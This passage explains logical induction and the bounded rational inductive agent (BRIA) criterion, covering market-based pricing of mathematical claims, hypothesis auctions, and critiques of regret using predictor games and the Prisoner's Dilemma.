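- **Prices run ahead of proofs.** Suppose an efficient program lists one theorem per day, and the proofs get longer and longer. The price of the theorem listed on day $n$ still approaches 1 dollar by day $n$, long before the proof appears.
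- **Unpredictable claims get their frequency.** Consider claims that a digit of π is a 7, at positions so remote that the agent cannot compute the digits in time. If no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out digits that are more often 7, the price approaches 10 cents.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to meet only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow.

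### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The construction combines all efficient traders into one and then sets prices against it. Day $n$ goes as follows.

1. The agent takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It runs each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3, … dollars, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds up all these trades, giving trader $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$.
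4. It searches for prices at which the combined trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Step 4 works because the theory allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. One can define an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it cannot gain. The agent needs only a close approximation to these prices.

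Without continuity, some sentences would have no stable price. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would always profit. A continuous trader must move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither. The price of such sentences approaches 50 cents. In the game with two constant experts, the learner had to randomize to make its loss change gradually, whereas here the gradual change comes from a restriction on the traders.

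### Comparison with a regret bound

The construction implies a bound that resembles the earlier ones with prior weights. The combined trader gains less than 1 dollar over all days, since its daily gains are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The budgets limit the total losses of its components to 2 dollars. From the day it joins, trader $k$ with budget $b$ can therefore never gain more than

$$3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$$

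dollars in any plausible world. For the tenth trader with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is 6,144 dollars.

That is stricter than it looks, because a trader can reinvest its winnings. Suppose traders learn whether each day's sentence is true before the next day. A trader who believes a sentence has probability $q$ when the price is $p$ can bet so that its wealth changes by a factor of $q/p$ if the sentence is true and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it is false. A forecaster's log loss on a sentence is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the truth, so the logarithm of the trader's wealth equals the agent's total log loss minus the trader's. As long as prices stay away from 0 and 1, this difference is at most $\ln 6{,}145 \approx 8.7$, however many days pass. For sentences of this kind, the criterion therefore amounts to a strong regret bound.

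In general, though, the criterion differs from a regret bound in three ways. The first is that a trader need not predict anything. If a sentence and its negation together cost less than 1 dollar, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what the sentence is about. Garrabrant and colleagues credit much of the method's success to this, because each trader can correct one kind of inconsistency in prices that the others helped set.

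A theorem's proof may also take a very long time to appear. Suppose the tenth trader buys a share whenever the price of the day's theorem is below 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying again. It makes at least 10 cents each time, so it can do this at most 61,440 times. But the waiting times can grow without limit, so this bound gives little information about when the prices will be right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives the time each theorem's price takes to come within a given distance of 1 dollar. Prices of unprovable sentences settle below 1 dollar, so a program could use such a function to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

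Finally, like Hannan consistency, the criterion constrains only behavior in the limit. It treats a trader that gains a billion dollars and then stops the same as one that never gains anything.

A version of the diagonal argument also shows that no logical inductor can be efficient in the sense that its traders are. If an efficient program could compute the prices, an efficient trader could run that program, work out whether "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. It would gain at least 50 cents each time. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the order no longer depends on the prices the trader observes. The known algorithm is far slower still, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

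### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues report that using those probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected reward fails, because it relies on claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. If the agent never takes an option, it never finds out whether its low estimate of that option's reward was right.

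Their own theory avoids such claims. In each round the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given, so the usual formula for regret is undefined. The agent also announces an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward.

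An agent is a BRIA for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions. The first, no overestimation, requires that its estimates not exceed its actual rewards $r_t$ on average in the long run.

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate. If a hypothesis does so in only finitely many rounds, the agent owes it nothing. Otherwise the agent must have a test set $M$ for it, a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. With $p_t$ as the promise, the hypothesis's record up to round $T$ is

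$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - p_t).$$

This record, counted only over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, must fall to minus infinity. The agent can therefore keep rejecting these higher promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the hypothesis keeps falling short of them.

Lower estimates help an agent avoid overestimating, but they make it harder to justify rejecting hypotheses. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it cannot justify rejecting hypotheses that promise a small positive reward and achieve it. If the agent always estimates 1, it never rejects a hypothesis, but it must earn an average reward of 1 to avoid overestimating.

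### Betting on distant digits of π

In the theory's main example, the agent can either bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise, or take a guaranteed payment of $x_t$. Suppose $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance. It should bet when the guaranteed payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.7, which earns 0.6 on average. The table adds the conditions one at a time.

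| Conditions | Agent's estimate in the long run | Lowest possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No overestimation | can be 0 | 0.4 |
| Also covers "take the payment", which promises $x_t$ | at least $x_t$ | 0.5 |
| Also covers "bet on the digit", which promises just under 1/2 | at least the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the agent may do the opposite of what it should. The hypothesis in the second row always delivers the reward it promises, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least $x_t$, and its rewards must match them on average, though it could still take the payment every time.

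The bet sometimes pays less than the last hypothesis promises. But because the agent cannot tell which digits are 1, the rounds it chooses for tests are typical, and the bet pays 1/2 on average in those rounds. If the hypothesis promises 0.49, its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent therefore has to accept this promise too, along with every promise between 0.49 and 1/2. The agent can then earn as much as it estimates only by choosing correctly in almost every round.

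Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can identify an option and a reward that the option guarantees, a BRIA earns at least that reward on average in the long run. They prove the same for the known mean of an option with unpredictable rewards, provided that no rule within the agent's time limit can select rounds with a different average.

Without promises, an agent could test hypotheses unfairly. Suppose it compares a policy that always takes the best option with one that takes a mediocre option. If it tests the first policy only in rounds where all the options are poor, that policy will have the lower average reward. With promises, the first policy can promise little reward in poor rounds and still achieve what it promised.

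### An auction among hypotheses

The construction of a BRIA gives every hypothesis an account, which starts at 0, and holds an auction in each round.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and announces the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
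4. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance.

Suppose a hypothesis has a balance of 2, always promises 0.9 and always earns 0.5. It pays 0.9 and receives 0.5 for each of its first three wins, which reduces its balance to 0.8. It then bids 0.8, which leaves it with 0.5. From then on, apart from its allowance, it can bid only the 0.5 that it actually earns.

The agent's total overestimation is the amount that winners have paid beyond the rewards they received. That money comes from allowances, so total overestimation can never exceed total allowances. To satisfy both conditions, each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, while the total paid out to all hypotheses per round must shrink to zero on average. The first requirement lets a hypothesis that has lost everything eventually afford another test.

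Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis $i$ an allowance of $1/(t\,i^2)$ in each round $t > i$. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{t}\,i^2)$ also satisfies the requirements. If a reliable hypothesis always bids 0.5, a newcomer must save up more than 0.5 before it can win.

| Allowance in round $t$ | Total overestimation in a million rounds | Hypothesis 10 has saved 0.5 after | Hypothesis 100 has saved 0.5 after |
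|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t\,i^2)$ | at most 24 | $5 \times 10^{22}$ rounds | more than $10^{2{,}000}$ rounds |
| $1/(\sqrt{t}\,i^2)$ | at most 3,300 | 800 rounds | 6.3 million rounds |

Both rules produce a BRIA, because the definition sets no deadline for testing a hypothesis. With the first rule, the agent's estimates are accurate early on, but in practice it would never test its hundredth hypothesis.

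The auction needs to run only the hypotheses that have begun to receive an allowance, and their number can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Theorem 1 uses this to show that if the class consists of hypotheses computable in time $O(g(t))$, some BRIA for it is computable in time $O(g(t)\,q(t))$, where $q$ can be any easily computed function that tends to infinity, however slowly. For example, if the hypotheses take $t^2$ steps, $t^2 \ln \ln t$ is enough for the agent. But $\ln \ln t$ is still only 2.6 after a million rounds, so an agent this fast would be considering just two or three hypotheses by then.

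By Theorem 2, the extra factor is unavoidable. No BRIA for all hypotheses computable in time $O(g(t))$ is itself computable in time $O(g(t))$ if it infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. The proof is another diagonal argument. If such an agent existed, the class would contain a hypothesis that, in those rounds, runs the agent's program, recommends an option the agent will not take, and promises 1. This hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent never tests it, so the agent is not a BRIA for the class.

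### The case against regret

Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of rejected options undefined, and they argue that regret is the wrong target even where one can define it. Their simplest example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the agent chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if a predictor that has the agent's program predicts that the agent will take the safe option, and 0 otherwise. The predictor is always right about a deterministic agent, so such an agent gets nothing whenever it takes the risky option.

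Suppose the agent takes the risky option in $m$ of $T$ rounds, and regret holds the predictions fixed. The agent earns $(T-m)/2$. Always taking the safe option would earn $T/2$, which is $m/2$ more. The risky option would have paid 1 in each of the $T-m$ rounds in which the agent played safe, so always taking it would earn $T-m$, which is $(T-m)/2$ more. Hence

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max\left(\frac{m}{2}, \frac{T-m}{2}\right) \ge \frac{T}{4}.$$

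No deterministic agent can do better than $T/4$, and the ones that achieve it do badly in terms of reward.

| Strategy | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Safe in half the rounds | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always risky | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that minimizes regret earns half of what it could. A BRIA takes the safe option in almost every round, because that option always delivers the reward of 1/2 promised by the hypothesis that recommends it. Policy regret would also favour the safe option if it accounted for predictions of the current move as well as reactions to past moves.

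One reply is that the agent should randomize. If it can flip coins whose outcomes the predictor cannot foresee, it can again achieve Hannan consistency, using algorithms such as EXP4. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with its own coin flips. If the agent chooses the safe option with probability 1/2, both options are worth 1/2 on average and the agent has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomize this way, but they object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on it.

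Regret isn't a good guide to reward even when the agent randomizes. In the same game, an agent that plays safe with probability 3/4 earns 0.5625 on average, more than the 0.5 it earns with no regret, but its regret against the risky option is 0.1875. Oesterheld and colleagues give a more extreme case based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets the rewards according to what it expects the agent to do. If the agent takes option 1 with probability $p$, option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$ and option 2 pays $p/4$ more.

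| Probability of option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Agent's expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with $p$, so an agent that minimizes regret also minimizes its reward. A BRIA that doesn't randomize learns to take option 1, because a promise of 0.75 for that option always holds.

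Many decision theorists would not be convinced by this example. They recommend option 2 because it never pays less than option 1, whatever the predictor has done, and they would say that the agent with $p = 1$ passes up 0.25 in every round. But the argument also holds when option 2 is no better than option 1. If both options pay $1/4 + p/2$, every strategy has zero regret, so minimizing regret gives the agent no reason to prefer one strategy to another, even though average rewards range from 0.25 to 0.75.

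All these cases require an environment that responds to the agent's choice or probabilities in the same round. They are no reason to give up regret bounds when the environment does not respond to the agent, as in weather forecasting. Regret bounds also show how quickly the agent learns.

### Games between BRIAs

Two BRIAs that play a game against each other can end up cooperating. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. A player's security level here is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their security levels, there are two BRIAs whose average play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, a BRIA never earns less than its security level in the long run if its class includes some very simple hypotheses.

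In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the security level is 1, which a player gets by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation pays 3 and is therefore possible, whereas two Hannan consistent learners must end up defecting. The proof builds BRIAs that work roughly like this:

- In 96% of rounds, both players cooperate and estimate that they will earn 2.
- In the other 4%, picked at random, one of them tests an action while the other defects.

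Each player averages at least 2.88, so neither overestimates. A player earns at most 1 during a test, so any hypothesis that promises more than 2 loses at least 1 per test. Both conditions therefore hold, and cooperation continues forever. Ordinary folk theorems rely on the threat of punishment in later rounds, but a BRIA considers only the reward of the current round.

This cooperation depends on unrepresentative tests. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 4 would get it in 96% of rounds, but the players test the hypothesis only when the opponent defects. Promises protect a hypothesis from unfair tests only if it can distinguish those rounds from the others, and here it cannot. The definition allows such tests because it requires only that the agent test a hypothesis infinitely often, even if the tests are unrepresentative.

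The theorem also allows much worse outcomes. Two BRIAs can defect in 99% of rounds. In Matching Pennies, any fixed action can lose every time, so the security level is the payoff from losing every round. One BRIA may therefore beat another 99% of the time, whereas a Hannan consistent learner at least breaks even. The theory shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely, and in games of pure conflict it guarantees less than a no-regret guarantee does.

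Logical induction suggests another way for programs to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove within a fixed budget that its opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent cooperating before any proof is available, and update it as related theorems are proved.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps Bayesian prediction and handles self-reference with an oracle. Its agents use the oracle to predict universes that may contain agents like themselves, and the oracle's answers must stay correct even in universes where agents consult it. Logical inductors and BRIAs need no such oracle, since ordinary programs can compute them.

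### Short-sighted choices

The definition of a BRIA doesn't account for how a choice affects later rounds. Suppose the agent chooses between rewards of 0.7 and 0.9, but whenever it takes the larger reward, both rewards are 0.5 lower in the next round. Always taking the smaller reward earns 0.7 per round, while always taking the larger one earns 0.4. If a hypothesis recommends the larger reward and promises exactly that amount, its promise is always accurate. A BRIA that covers this hypothesis must take the larger reward in almost every round, so it averages 0.4. Mini-batches or increasingly long phases, which helped regret-minimizing learners against tit-for-tat, would let the agent treat many rounds as one decision, but the criterion would then apply to a different problem.

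Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make an agent's estimates consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit. They conjecture that one could build BRIAs from logical inductors by adding random or pseudorandom choices. The definition of rationality would still not require randomization, even though this construction would use it.
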